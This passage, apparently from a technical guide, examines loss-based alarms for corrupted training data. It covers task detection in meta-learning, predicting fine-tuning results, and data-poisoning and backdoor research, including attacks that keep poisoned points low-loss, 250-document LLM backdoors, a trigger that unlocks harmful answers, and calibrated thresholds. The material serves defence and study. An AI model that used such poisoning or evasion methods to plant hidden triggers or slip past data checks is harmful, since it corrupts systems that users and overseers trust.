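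Jiang and colleagues tested MAML with a four-layer network on 2,000 tasks, each with five classes and five support photographs per class, as in the example above. All the classes were new to the network. The table gives the average accuracy on the query photographs in per cent, where guessing would give 20.

| Test tasks | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 63.99 | 53.01 (miniImageNet) |
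| Scenes (SUN) | 71.45 | 59.08 (miniImageNet) |
| Various objects (miniImageNet) | 60.90 | 41.58 (birds) |

MAML clearly does worse on foreign tasks, which gives premise 3 some support. But its accuracy on them is still far above the 20 per cent it could reach on a shuffled task. The accuracies don't determine the losses, which also depend on how confident the network is when it is wrong.

Averages over thousands of tasks also don't show how much single tasks vary. Each task had only 75 query photographs, so its accuracy has a standard error of about 6 points from chance alone, and some tasks are harder than others. A threshold that flagged most bird tasks for the network trained on miniImageNet would probably also flag many of them for the network trained on birds.

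### A learnable rule that looks like noise

A sharper test keeps the inputs familiar and changes only what the model must predict. *Online Fast Adaptation and Knowledge Accumulation (OSAKA)* (2020) includes an experiment in which networks are pretrained to recognise letters and then receive a stream of four-class tasks. Some tasks use letters from the familiar alphabet, and others use a new alphabet. In a third kind, the letters are familiar but the network must identify the font.

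At each step the network classifies a new batch before it receives the labels and learns from them, so accuracy is always measured on data it has not yet trained on. The table gives this accuracy in per cent for tasks that lasted 50 steps on average, and guessing would score 25%.

| Method | Familiar alphabet | New alphabet | Fonts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 90.3 | 65.7 | 37.9 |
| Continuous training without pretraining | 63.7 | 59.5 | 50.7 |
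| Continual-MAML | 93.4 | 86.7 | 72.0 |

MAML returns to the same initial parameters for every batch, and on the font tasks it did only 13 points better than guessing. A network without any pretraining did better because it kept learning, and Continual-MAML, which also updates its initial parameters, reached 72 per cent. Someone who relied on MAML's result alone might therefore wrongly conclude that the font labels were mostly noise.

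This comparison depends on the length of the tasks and on which parts of the model can update. When tasks lasted only ten steps on average, MAML reached 40.4 per cent on fonts, and the network without pretraining reached 26.9 per cent, barely above chance. On the longer font tasks, a variant of MAML that adapts only the output layer reached 33.2 per cent, even lower than MAML itself. Poor adaptation can therefore mean that the training was too short or changed too little of the network.

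*Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* (2018) reports a similar result for control tasks in which motors malfunction. When the test tasks differed drastically from the training tasks, such as when all the motors changed at once, adapting to a few recent observations was not enough. Continuing to update the model worked if the fault stayed the same, but led to overfitting to recent data if the fault kept changing.

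### Direct tests of the loss as a task detector

Few experiments directly test whether the loss on a set of examples reveals a foreign task. Methods for closely related problems often judge inputs one at a time. In *Meta-Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space*, Iwata and Kumagai (2022) fit a density model to a new task's support set, then use it to decide whether a single input belongs to one of that task's classes.

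Park, Almecija and colleagues (2022), in *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, do test whole tasks. In their tasks, the model has to learn a function from a few points, such as a sine wave with unknown height and phase. Their method, LUMA, uses training tasks to learn a bell curve over the parameters of a simplified network. This gives a joint bell curve over the outputs y at any set of inputs, with mean m and covariance matrix C. The score is the loss on all K points together, before any adaptation:

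loss = ½ × [(y − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m) + ln det C + K ln 2π]

The covariances let the score detect a foreign rule even if every point looks ordinary on its own. Suppose two outputs each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation in familiar tasks is 0.9. The values 1 and −1 are equally probable for either output alone, but the pair (1, −1) has a loss of 11.01 nats, compared with 1.53 for (1, 1).

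LUMA computes this loss before adapting, but the score already includes the effect of adaptation. By the chain rule of probability, the joint loss equals the loss on the first point plus the loss on each later point after the model has adapted to the earlier ones. In the example, the first output has a loss of 1.42 nats in both pairs. After adapting to it, the model predicts a second output near 0.9, so a value of 1 adds 0.11 nats, while a value of −1 adds 9.59. The joint loss is a sum of held-out losses, so memorisation cannot lower it.

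Park and colleagues measured how well this and similar scores separate familiar from foreign tasks. The table gives some of their AUROC values, in per cent, for five points per task.

| Method | Familiar: sines. Foreign: lines, quadratics | Familiar: sines, lines. Foreign: quadratics |
|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Conditional neural process | 99.9 | 50.9 |
| PLATIPUS (probabilistic MAML) | 82.0 | 66.8 |
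| Deep kernel transfer | 25.3 | 19.5 |

With one familiar family of functions, two of the four methods were nearly perfect. With two familiar families, only LUMA was still nearly perfect, using a separate bell curve for each family. The conditional neural process fell to chance, which Park and colleagues attribute to the way it compresses every set of points into a single summary. Deep kernel transfer did worse than chance in both settings, so it usually gave unfamiliar tasks a lower loss than familiar ones, much as Glow did with house numbers. Deep kernel transfer's AUROC was still below 50 per cent with ten points per task.

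These results show that a task's loss can detect unfamiliar tasks very well if the model represents the familiar ones well. But the functions were synthetic, and the network had only two hidden layers of 40 units. Park and colleagues also predicted the orientation of objects in images, but they tested only the accuracy of those predictions. LUMA doesn't yet handle classification, so the experiment with shuffled photographs would need a different method.

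### The level of the loss and its slope

Research on artificial curiosity, notably by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, suggests looking at how fast the error falls. A learner that seeks learning progress works on a task only while its error is falling, so it doesn't get stuck on noise, where its error stays high.

A flat loss curve has more than one possible cause, though. These invented held-out losses, in nats, are for tasks with five classes:

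| Task | After 20 steps | After 100 steps | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already learned | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Foreign but learnable | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Shuffled labels | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |

After 20 steps, the foreign and shuffled tasks have similar losses, but the slope over the next 80 steps distinguishes them. The curve is flat both for the shuffled task and for a task the model has already learned, so the user needs the level of the loss to distinguish those two. A learner choosing what to practise can skip both tasks, but an alarm that flagged every flat curve would reject sound data that the model already fits.

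Progress has to be measured on held-out data, because memorisation also lowers the training loss on a shuffled task. A model that makes no progress at first can also improve with more training. On the font tasks, the network without pretraining was near chance when tasks lasted ten steps and at twice the chance level when they lasted 50.

### Jumps in the loss as changes of task

The loss can also help find where one task ends and the next begins in a stream of data. In 2019, Aljundi, Kelchtermans and Tuytelaars studied this setting, which they call task-free continual learning. If the loss has levelled off and then suddenly jumps, the most likely explanation is that the task has changed.

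Continual-MAML uses a comparison that rules out some other explanations. It keeps a set of fast parameters, adapted to the recent data, and a set of slow parameters, from which adaptation starts. For each new batch it computes

loss with the current fast parameters − loss with parameters freshly adapted to this batch from the slow ones

If the difference is below a threshold, the method treats the task as unchanged and continues to train the fast parameters. Otherwise it treats the task as new, updates the slow parameters with what it has learned, and starts adapting again. A batch that is hard for both sets of parameters produces two high losses, but the difference between them is small, so the batch doesn't trigger the detector. The second loss works like a reference model's loss.

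When tasks lasted 50 steps on average, this mechanism raised accuracy by 11.5 points on the stream of letters and fonts and by 2.4 points on a stream of ImageNet photographs. With ten steps per task, the results were inconclusive, probably because the model had little time left to benefit from recognising that a task had continued.

A jump in the loss shows that the task has changed, but the new task may be one the model has already learned well. The held-out loss after a few steps of adaptation is better evidence of whether the task is unfamiliar. *Deep Online Learning via Meta-Learning* describes a method that keeps a probability for each task encountered so far. The method recognised both new and returning motor faults without predefined categories.

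Continual-MAML also does the opposite of a loss alarm by making a larger update to its slow parameters when the loss exceeds a second threshold, because a high loss may mean that the task is out-of-distribution. This helped with the ImageNet photographs but slightly reduced accuracy on the letters and fonts. None of these tasks were corrupted, and if the stream had included shuffled tasks, the same rule would have made the largest updates on the worst data.

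Someone has to choose both thresholds. *Algorithm Design for Online Meta-Learning with Task Boundary Detection* (2023), which presents a similar method, also sets its thresholds heuristically and tests how sensitive the results are to them.

### Predicting the result of fine-tuning from a short run

People fine-tuning large language models often need to know whether a dataset is worth a full run. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) predict the result of a full run from a trial of 100 steps. They fine-tuned LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct more than 1,300 times, varying the learning rate, the batch size, the size of the dataset (500 to 25,000 examples) and the share of wrong labels (up to 20 per cent). For each run they recorded the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, averaged over three seeds.

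TuneAhead describes each planned run with 24 numbers. Fourteen come from the dataset, including its size, its shares of near-duplicates and outliers, and its perplexity under the original model. The other ten come from the trial run and include the initial loss, the slope and variance of the loss curve, and the size and consistency of the gradients. A set of decision trees, trained on past runs, predicts the score from these numbers.

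Luo and colleagues tested the predictions on 370 held-out runs. The table gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points and the share of predictions within 3 points of the true score.

| Basis of the prediction | Error | Within 3 points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolated loss of the trial run | 7.43 | 32.8 |
| Perplexity before training | 6.58 | 32.8 |
| 14 dataset features | 3.50 | 49.3 |
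| 10 trial-run features | 3.38 | 55.6 |
| Slope of the trial run's loss | 3.33 | 67.5 |
| Results of smaller models (ProxyLM) | 2.11 | 85.8 |
| All 24 features (TuneAhead) | 1.47 | 95.1 |

The slope of the loss was a much better predictor than its level before training, and it worked as well alone as with the nine other features from the trial run. Combining those features with features of the dataset itself more than halved the error. A trial run took about eight minutes on average, and extending it to 200 steps barely improved the predictions.

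Someone could use the predictions to choose which runs to complete. With a required score of 55 per cent, TuneAhead would have selected 36.1 per cent of the runs and kept 94.5 per cent of the successful ones, saving 58.4 per cent of the computation. With a required score of 70 per cent, which only 2.9 per cent of the runs reached, it would have selected 8.8 per cent of the runs and kept 84 per cent of the successful ones. Only about 28 per cent of the selected runs would then have succeeded, because rare successes, like rare errors, are hard to pick out.

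The predictor was less accurate for other models, with an error of 5.02 points for Llama-3-8B and 3.75 for Qwen2-0.5B. Luo and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, on 400 and 450 runs respectively, and they attribute the larger errors to the smaller number of runs. A new base model may therefore need its own set of completed runs. The error could also be larger on an unrelated dataset, because the 370 test runs used datasets derived from the same kinds of public sources as the training runs.

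In one failed run, TuneAhead correctly predicted a low score and attributed it to an unstable loss, duplicates and outliers. Luo and colleagues lowered the learning rate, changed the optimiser's settings and removed duplicates and outliers, and the MMLU score rose from 20.2 to 48.7 per cent. Because they made these changes together, the result doesn't show whether the data or the settings had caused the failure. Their explanation of the loss curve is also hard to follow, because they define loss stability as the variance of the loss, so a high value should mean an unstable run, but here they treat a low value as a sign of instability.

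A low prediction is also weak evidence that a dataset is corrupted, because it predicts the model's MMLU score, not its held-out loss on the dataset's own task. Well-written customer-service replies could teach a model to answer customers and still get a low prediction if training on them lowers the model's general-knowledge score.

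## Deliberately corrupted data that is easy to fit

The fourth premise behind the loss alarm is that nobody has deliberately made bad data easy to fit. This is a safe assumption for accidental errors, because an annotator who mislabels a cat isn't trying to influence the network. But someone who poisons data chooses examples for their effect on the model and, if they expect a loss alarm, can also choose examples with low loss.

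### Errors that agree with each other

Scattered wrong labels keep a high loss mainly because similar examples contradict them. An attacker can avoid this conflict by giving the corrupted examples a shared feature that clean examples lack, so that the corrupted examples' updates reinforce one another.

The simplified model of training shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 200 of the 10,000 photographs in the running example have the same small mark and the wrong label "truck". Suppose also that the mark adds 0.1 to H_ij for every pair of marked photographs, where H_ij measures how much fitting one photograph helps to fit another. If the marked photographs all have the same error and the rest have none, that shared error starts to shrink at a rate of at least 200 × 0.1 = 20. On the same scale, the rate for the lone mislabelled cat among 99 correctly labelled ones was 0.04. The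 network therefore begins to fit the marked photographs' labels at least 500 times as fast as the cat's equally wrong label.

### Poisoned points that pass a loss filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested whether an attacker can defeat filters that remove unusual training data. They mainly used linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of an input's features and choose between two classes by its sign. Training minimised the hinge loss,

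max(0, 1 − y × weighted sum)

where the label y is +1 or −1. The loss is zero once the sum has the right sign and a size of at least 1.

Koh and colleagues tested a loss defence, which is a simple loss alarm. The defender trains a model on all the data, clean and poisoned, discards the 5 per cent of each class with the highest loss, and trains again on the rest. They also tested four other filters, which remove points far from the centre of their class, far from their nearest neighbours, or unusual in some other geometric sense. The attacker could add points equal to 3 per cent of the clean data, choosing both their inputs and labels, and knew the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. Real attackers may know less, but Koh and colleagues argue that a defence should withstand well-informed ones.

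The strongest attack raised the test error from 3 to 24 per cent on the Enron dataset of spam and ordinary email, and from 12 to 29 per cent on IMDB film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative. These figures are for whichever of the five filters worked best. The Enron attack added about 124 emails and the filter discarded about 213, so it could have removed all the poisoned emails if they had been split evenly between the two classes.

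The loss filter did help against an older attack, in which the attacker chose poisoned points without trying to keep their final loss low. With the filter in place, that attack raised the Enron error only to 10 per cent. In the newer attack, the attacker starts from decoy parameters, which they want the defender's model to learn. These parameters fit the clean training data fairly well but make many errors on the test data. The attacker then looks for points that push training towards the decoy parameters and have a low loss under them.

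Poisoned points therefore need not have a high loss under the poisoned model, because they have helped to shape the model that judges them. These invented hinge losses illustrate the effect:

| Email | Model trained on clean data | Model trained on poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Unusual but correctly labelled | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Poisoned | 3.0 | 0.2 |

The defender sees only the last column, so the filter discards the unusual email and keeps the poisoned one. A reference model trained on trusted data would reveal the difference. But Koh and colleagues leave open whether a small trusted dataset is enough, and an attacker may poison that dataset too.

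### When stronger regularisation helps the attacker

Regularisation discourages a model from relying heavily on a few examples. Koh and colleagues used a common form that adds (λ/2) × (sum of squared parameters) to the training loss, so a larger λ keeps the parameters smaller. Regularisation can help against random labels, as dropout did by slowing memorisation, and one might expect it to limit the influence of poisoned points too.

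In the Enron experiments, test error generally rose with the regularisation strength λ when the defender filtered by distance from the class centre. That filter doesn't depend on the model, so it removed the same points at every λ. Koh and colleagues explain that a strongly regularised model is harder to fit to the poisoned and clean points at the same time. A more flexible model can fit the poisoned points with less damage to its predictions elsewhere.

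Increasing the regularisation strength λ had mixed effects with the loss filter. It changed the model so that some poisoned points that had passed the filter now had a high enough loss for the filter to remove them. But one of the three attacks at first became more effective against the filter as λ rose above the value the attacker had assumed. Regularisation can therefore improve detection while making the remaining poisoned points more harmful.

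The loss filter also greatly reduced the damage when the defender unexpectedly made a single pass over the data instead of training to the minimum, or used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected. The attacks remained effective against the other four filters. An attacker's uncertainty about the defender's model therefore gives a loss alarm some protection, though the attacker can allow for it by aiming for an even lower loss.

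### How far the result applies to deep networks

The attacks assume that training finds the parameters with the lowest possible loss, which is reasonable for these linear classifiers because their loss has no local minima to get stuck in. Deep networks can end up with very different parameters, and Koh and colleagues warn that an attack that works with one random seed may fail with another. They leave open whether their attacks would work on deep networks, so the rise to 24 per cent is not an estimate of the risk to them.

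Even among linear classifiers, some datasets were hard to attack. The attacks barely changed the error in telling handwritten ones from sevens, and raised it only from 1 to 8 per cent on pictures of dogs and fish. Koh and colleagues suggest that the email and review datasets were more vulnerable because they have more features and less clearly separated classes, but they did not test this explanation.

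### Why networks learn backdoors quickly

The best evidence from deep networks concerns backdoor attacks, which have a narrower aim. They tie a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture, to an output the attacker has chosen. The network behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, so the attack is hard to detect from ordinary test accuracy.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) applied nine backdoor attacks to CIFAR-10, each poisoning 10 per cent of the training images. For all nine, the average training loss fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. An alarm that flagged the images with the highest loss at that point would probably have caught fewer poisoned images than picking at random.

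The network learns the backdoor quickly because a single feature predicts the label. To recognise trucks, it has to combine many features that vary from picture to picture, whereas a fixed patch looks the same in every picture and always appears with the same label. The loss also fell faster for the more successful attacks. Li and colleagues argue that this is an unavoidable weakness of backdoors, since a trigger that is hard to learn would be less effective or require more poisoned examples.

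Shen and Sanghavi (2018) had earlier found the opposite in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*. Their network, trained on CIFAR-10 with 250 backdoor examples, was at first more accurate on the clean examples than on the backdoor ones. Li and colleagues object that this experiment covered only a simple type of attack. But that type was among the six that their own network learned within two epochs, so the number of poisoned examples is a more likely explanation for the difference. Li and colleagues used 5,000, twenty times as many, and found that the loss on poisoned images fell faster when those images made up a larger share of the data. The simplified model also predicts this, because the shared error shrinks faster when there are more marked photographs.

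If this is right, poisoned examples may have a high loss early in training when there are few of them and a low loss when there are many. For some numbers in between, their loss would be about the same as that of clean examples, so no loss threshold could separate them from the clean ones.

### Looking for unusually low losses

Anti-Backdoor Learning looks for poisoned examples among those with the lowest losses. Deleting the low-loss examples isn't enough, because some poisoned examples have a higher loss than the average suggests, and some attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned examples. After about 20 epochs, many clean examples also have a low loss, so they would be deleted too.

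The method therefore changes the training in two stages. For the first 20 epochs, it replaces the loss ℓ on each example by

sign(ℓ − 0.5) × ℓ

While ℓ is above 0.5 nats, training lowers it as usual. Once it falls below 0.5, which means that the label has a probability above 0.61, the sign changes and training pushes the loss back up. This keeps most clean examples near 0.5, while many poisoned examples drop so fast that they end up well below it. The program then sets aside the 1 per cent of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, it minimises

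average loss on the other 99 per cent − average loss on the isolated 1 per cent

The minus sign makes training raise the loss on the isolated examples, which weakens the link between the trigger and its label. With 5,000 poisoned images, the 500 isolated examples include at most a tenth of them. The network can still unlearn the backdoor because all the poisoned images share the same trigger, which is also why it learned the backdoor quickly.

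Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7 to 7.7 per cent. This is the share of test images with the trigger that the network assigns to the attacker's class. The table shows the rate, in per cent, after the defence for three attacks with 10 or 50 per cent of the data poisoned. Without the defence, these attacks always succeeded at both poisoning levels.

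| Trigger | 10% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 70% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern (BadNets) | 3.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Second image blended in (Blend) | 16.2 | 27.3 | 62.3 |
| Pattern that varies by image (Dynamic) | 18.5 | 25.7 | 69.4 |

Li and colleagues suggest that blended triggers are harder to isolate because clean photographs can contain similar patterns.

The defence also isolates 1 per cent of the data when nothing is poisoned. On clean CIFAR-10, this lowered accuracy from 89.1 to 88.4 per cent. Someone who distrusts the data can reasonably accept this small drop, but nearly all ordinary training would lose accuracy with no benefit.

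### A few hundred documents among billions of tokens

Attackers may need far fewer poisoned examples than these percentages suggest. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models received more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The poisoned documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

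The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. A limit of 0.1 per cent bad data would allow over 600 times as much.

An alarm on the average loss cannot detect so little data. Suppose ordinary text has a loss of 2 nats per token and every poisoned token has a loss of 12.2 nats, the noise floor for tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000. The 420,000 poisoned tokens would raise the average by less than 0.00002 nats. An alarm on single documents could detect the poisoned ones, since most gibberish of this kind has a very high loss. But if the dataset had 150 million documents and the alarm wrongly flagged one clean document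 in a thousand, the 250 poisoned documents would be mixed in with about 150,000 false alarms.

Gibberish is also unusually easy to detect with an alarm on single documents. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues trained a model to switch from English to German after the trigger. In a third, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The poisoned examples in both experiments contain fluent text, so their loss may look normal. In the fine-tuning experiment too, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

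The gibberish backdoor also shows that a model can learn from data whose loss stays high. The model learns that random tokens follow the trigger, but it can't predict which ones. Unless it memorises them, its loss on them stays at or above 12.2 nats even after the backdoor works. It is therefore a mistake to keep such documents just because the model doesn't seem to be fitting them.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that makes a model helpful and safe, so 250 documents may not be enough to compromise a finished product. For the language switch, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. More complex behaviours might also require more examples.

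### Data that is harmless alone

A trial run on the suspect data alone can also mislead. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept 5,000 of the lists, none of which contained a German word. A copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the instruction, a copy fine-tuned on the combined lists answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

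Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name and the task always occur together, so German could be linked to either. Clean lists contain the task without the name or German, which ties German to "Michael". A classifier of handwritten digits behaved similarly. With 500 mislabelled digits marked by a white patch in the training data, the patch caused the classifier to misread 9.8 per cent of test digits from other classes as sevens. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the rate to 60.5 per cent.

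The poisoned lists probably had a low loss from the start, because the model that trained on them was a copy of the model that wrote them, with only one instruction added for the writing. A loss alarm on single examples would then miss them, and so would a test of the fine-tuned model's behaviour if it had trained on those lists alone. A behaviour test wouldn't always miss them, though, since another model, Gemma-3-4b-it, learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists alone.

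### Defences with guarantees

Shen and Sanghavi give a mathematical guarantee for a method that removes high losses repeatedly. In each round, the program computes the loss on every example, keeps the share α with the lowest loss, and trains on those. For linear models with squared loss, they prove that with high probability

new distance ≤ ½ × old distance + noise terms

where the distance is between the learned parameters and the true ones. Without the noise terms, three rounds would reduce a distance of 8 to 1. The noise terms don't vanish even with unlimited data, so the method gets close to the true parameters but need not reach them. A similar result holds for some non-linear models with a single layer of trainable parameters.

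The guarantee allows arbitrary errors in the labels but requires the inputs to be intact. The clean share must exceed a constant, and α must be smaller than the clean share, which the user usually doesn't know. Every large enough subset of the examples must also determine all the parameters well. A backdoor can violate this last condition, because if the trigger appears only in the poisoned examples, the clean ones contain no information about the weight the model should give it. The guarantee also doesn't cover the attacks by Koh and colleagues, because they alter the inputs.

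*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) uses gradients instead of losses to detect poisoned examples. It computes the gradient of the loss on each example and finds the direction in which these gradients vary most. Poisoned examples have to pull the parameters in a common direction to have much effect, so their gradients can stand out as a group even if each example has an ordinary loss. On spam data with 1 per cent corruption, the method's test error was 7.4 per cent, compared with 13.4 to 20.5 per cent for other defences and 3 per cent without corruption.

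Sever also has theoretical guarantees. Koh and colleagues note that such guarantees depend on assumptions about the data's distribution, and they suggest testing Sever against attacks designed to defeat it. *GradSentry* (2026) applies a related idea to fine-tuning language models. It measures how widely each example's gradient spreads over different directions, and the spread was larger for poisoned examples than for clean ones. Computing a separate gradient for every example can take a lot of memory.

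### Watching both ends of the loss

Scattered errors tend to have a high loss and many backdoor examples a low one. A defender who flags both extremes would also flag easy, correct examples, which have a low loss too, so the defender needs other evidence to tell them from backdoors. *Progressive Poisoned Data Isolation for Training-time Backdoor Defense* (2023) describes several later detectors that look for this evidence in the model's behaviour, for example by amplifying an image's pixel values and checking whether the prediction stays the same.

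*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) combines the entropy of the suspect model's predictions, which is low when the model is confident, with the cross-entropy of the supplied label under CLIP, a separately trained model. If an image of a cat with a trigger patch is labeled "truck", the suspect model may give that label a high probability while CLIP gives it a very low one, and this disagreement exposes the example. If the attacker puts the trigger only on real trucks, CLIP will also support the label, leaving only the suspect model's unusual confidence as a clue.

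### Attackers who know the defence

Researchers now often test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works. To test the CLIP-guided method this way, they varied the trigger's position and strength to make the suspect model less confident. The method missed many poisoned examples with weak triggers but caught most of those with strong ones.

*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) presents a defence that separates examples by how much their loss falls late in training. The researchers designed a trigger to make this late fall in loss similar for clean and poisoned examples. The attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time without the defence and 1.4 per cent with it. They suggest the attack failed because they had tuned the trigger on a different model from the defender's, so an attacker with a closer copy might do better.

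*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a defence that uses a separate branch of the network to absorb whatever it learns first. Because this defence assumes that networks learn backdoors quickly, the researchers also designed an attack with triggers intended to slow the learning of the poisoned examples. On CIFAR-10, the attack still implanted a backdoor with a success rate of 99.99 per cent. If the triggers did slow learning as intended, a backdoor can be both slow to learn and highly effective, contrary to what Li and colleagues argued.

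In these tests, the same researchers designed the defence and the attack on it. They have less reason than a real attacker to keep looking for a weakness, so a failed attack is only modest evidence that the defence is secure.

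## Setting the threshold and choosing what to do with flagged data

A loss or a margin only ranks examples by how suspect they are. Someone has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to the examples above it, and each choice depends on the other. A false alarm takes a minute to dismiss if a person checks every flag, but it may remove the only picture of a fox at night from the training data if a program deletes every flagged photograph.

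### Fixed shares and mixtures

The simplest threshold flags a fixed share of the data, as Co-teaching does in every batch. This suits a user who needs to know the number of flags in advance, such as one who can pay for exactly 500 checks. But the number doesn't depend on how many examples are bad. In the running example, a share of 5 per cent gives 500 flags whether none of the 10,000 labels are wrong or 2,000 are.

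A mixture model, as in DivideMix, adapts the cut-off to the losses. Zhao, Fard and Wu (2025), in *MANTRA*, use a version that doesn't assume two groups but chooses the number of curves. Their method screens data while a language model learns to summarise program code or to classify changes to code by purpose. It fits mixtures with different numbers of bell curves and keeps the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion,

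BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

where L is the likelihood of the losses under the mixture, k is the number of parameters in the mixture and n is the number of examples. In principle, the criterion can settle on a single curve when the data contains no errors. But with 10,000 examples, an extra curve adds three parameters and therefore only 27.6 to the penalty, so it pays for itself once ln L rises by 13.8. A long tail of hard but correct examples could easily achieve that. A second curve is therefore weak evidence of a second kind of data.

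The timing of the filter also matters. Zhao and colleagues replaced 5 per cent of the code summaries with random tokens and tracked the average loss. For CodeBERT, a small model, the loss on corrupted examples fell from 5.36 in the first epoch to 4.00 in the tenth, while the loss on clean examples fell from 4.86 to 2.05. For CodeT5+, the corrupted examples had the lower loss in the first epoch, 1.74 against 2.14, and the higher loss from the second epoch on. A filter that acted after one epoch would have tended to remove clean examples from that run. Their method waits three epochs with summaries and five with code changes, numbers they chose after studying the loss curves.

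### Calibrating on trusted data

Neither approach tells the user how many sound examples the alarm will flag. A set of trusted examples can supply that figure, as Hult, Zachariah and Stoica (2022), in *Diagnostic Tool for Out-of-Sample Model Evaluation*, prove. Take a fixed model and n trusted examples that it hasn't trained on, and sort their losses from lowest to highest. For a false-alarm rate of at most α, the threshold is the loss in position

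k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 trusted examples and a rate of 5 per cent, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the alarm flags a new example if its loss exceeds the 95th smallest trusted loss. If the new example is correct and comes from the same source as the trusted ones, its loss is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 losses. The alarm flags it only if its loss is among the five largest, which has a probability of 5 in 100. Ties can only lower this probability.

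The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the loss distribution or the quality of the model, and it works for any numerical score, including the margin. A rate of 5 per cent requires at least 19 trusted examples, because with fewer, k is larger than n and no finite threshold has the guarantee. A rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99.

The 5 per cent is also an average over all the trusted sets that the user might have drawn. Any particular set gives a threshold that is somewhat too strict or too lax. If the losses have no ties, the true false-alarm rate varies from set to set as follows:

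| Trusted examples | Threshold for 5 per cent | Standard deviation of the true rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | Largest loss | 4.8 |
| 99 | 95th smallest | 2.2 |
| 999 | 950th smallest | 0.7 |

With 99 examples, about one trusted set in 40 gives a true rate above 10 per cent.

The condition that the new example comes from the same source is easy to violate. Hult and colleagues fitted a curve to 100 points and measured its errors on two test sets. The relation between input and output was the same in both, but the inputs in one had a different average and a wider spread. The loss that at most 5 per cent of new points should exceed was nearly twice as high for these shifted inputs. A threshold calibrated on the unshifted inputs would therefore raise too many false alarms on the shifted ones. Setting a separate threshold for each subject requires a separate trusted set for each,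 and rare subjects may not have 19 trusted examples.

The trusted examples must also be free of errors. If ten of the 99 have wrong labels and the ten highest losses, the threshold, which is the 95th smallest loss, is the sixth lowest of those ten. The alarm will then miss about 55 per cent of new errors of the same kind.

The table compares calibration with a fixed share when both methods aim at 5 per cent. It gives the expected numbers of false alarms and misses, assuming that every wrong label in the running example has a higher loss than every correct one.

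| Wrong labels | Fixed share: false alarms | Fixed share: misses | Calibrated: false alarms | Calibrated: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 200 | 300 | 0 | 490 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1,500 | 400 | 0 |

On clean data the methods perform equally badly. Calibration is better when errors are common, because it can flag more examples as errors increase. It misses no errors only if we assume a perfect ranking, because trusted examples contain no information about the losses of bad ones. An attacker can give poisoned data a low loss without violating the guarantee.

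### Why losses from training break the guarantee

The ranking argument fails if the model has trained on the trusted examples and not on the new one. Suppose a network has trained on the 99 photographs until each has a loss below 0.05 nats, while new correct photographs typically have a loss of 0.2 nats. Nearly every new photograph then ranks 100th and is flagged.

The opposite mismatch is more likely with a loss alarm, which scores examples while the model trains on them. If the threshold comes from held-out examples, correct training examples will rarely exceed it, because training has lowered their loss. The same happens to wrong labels as the model memorises them, so the alarm misses more and more of them even though its false-alarm rate is low.

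The user can score each new batch before the first update on it, and score the trusted examples with the same copy of the model. Scoring 99 trusted examples alongside a batch of 128 photographs adds noticeable computation. Alternatively, the user can mix the trusted examples into the training data at random. The model has then trained on both groups, and a correct new example is again equally likely to have any rank. Hult and colleagues state their result for a fixed model, but it holds as long as the losses are interchangeable in this sense. Mixing in the trusted examples therefore restores the limit on false alarms, but a wrong label that the model has already memorised will no longer have a high loss.

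The threshold also applies only to the training settings used to calibrate it. In an experiment with handwritten digits, Hult and colleagues strengthened the regularisation of a small network. Moderate regularisation lowered the threshold for a 1 per cent rate, but the thresholds for 5 and 10 per cent rose throughout the range they show. Anyone who changes the settings should therefore recalibrate the threshold.

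### Matching the response to the cost

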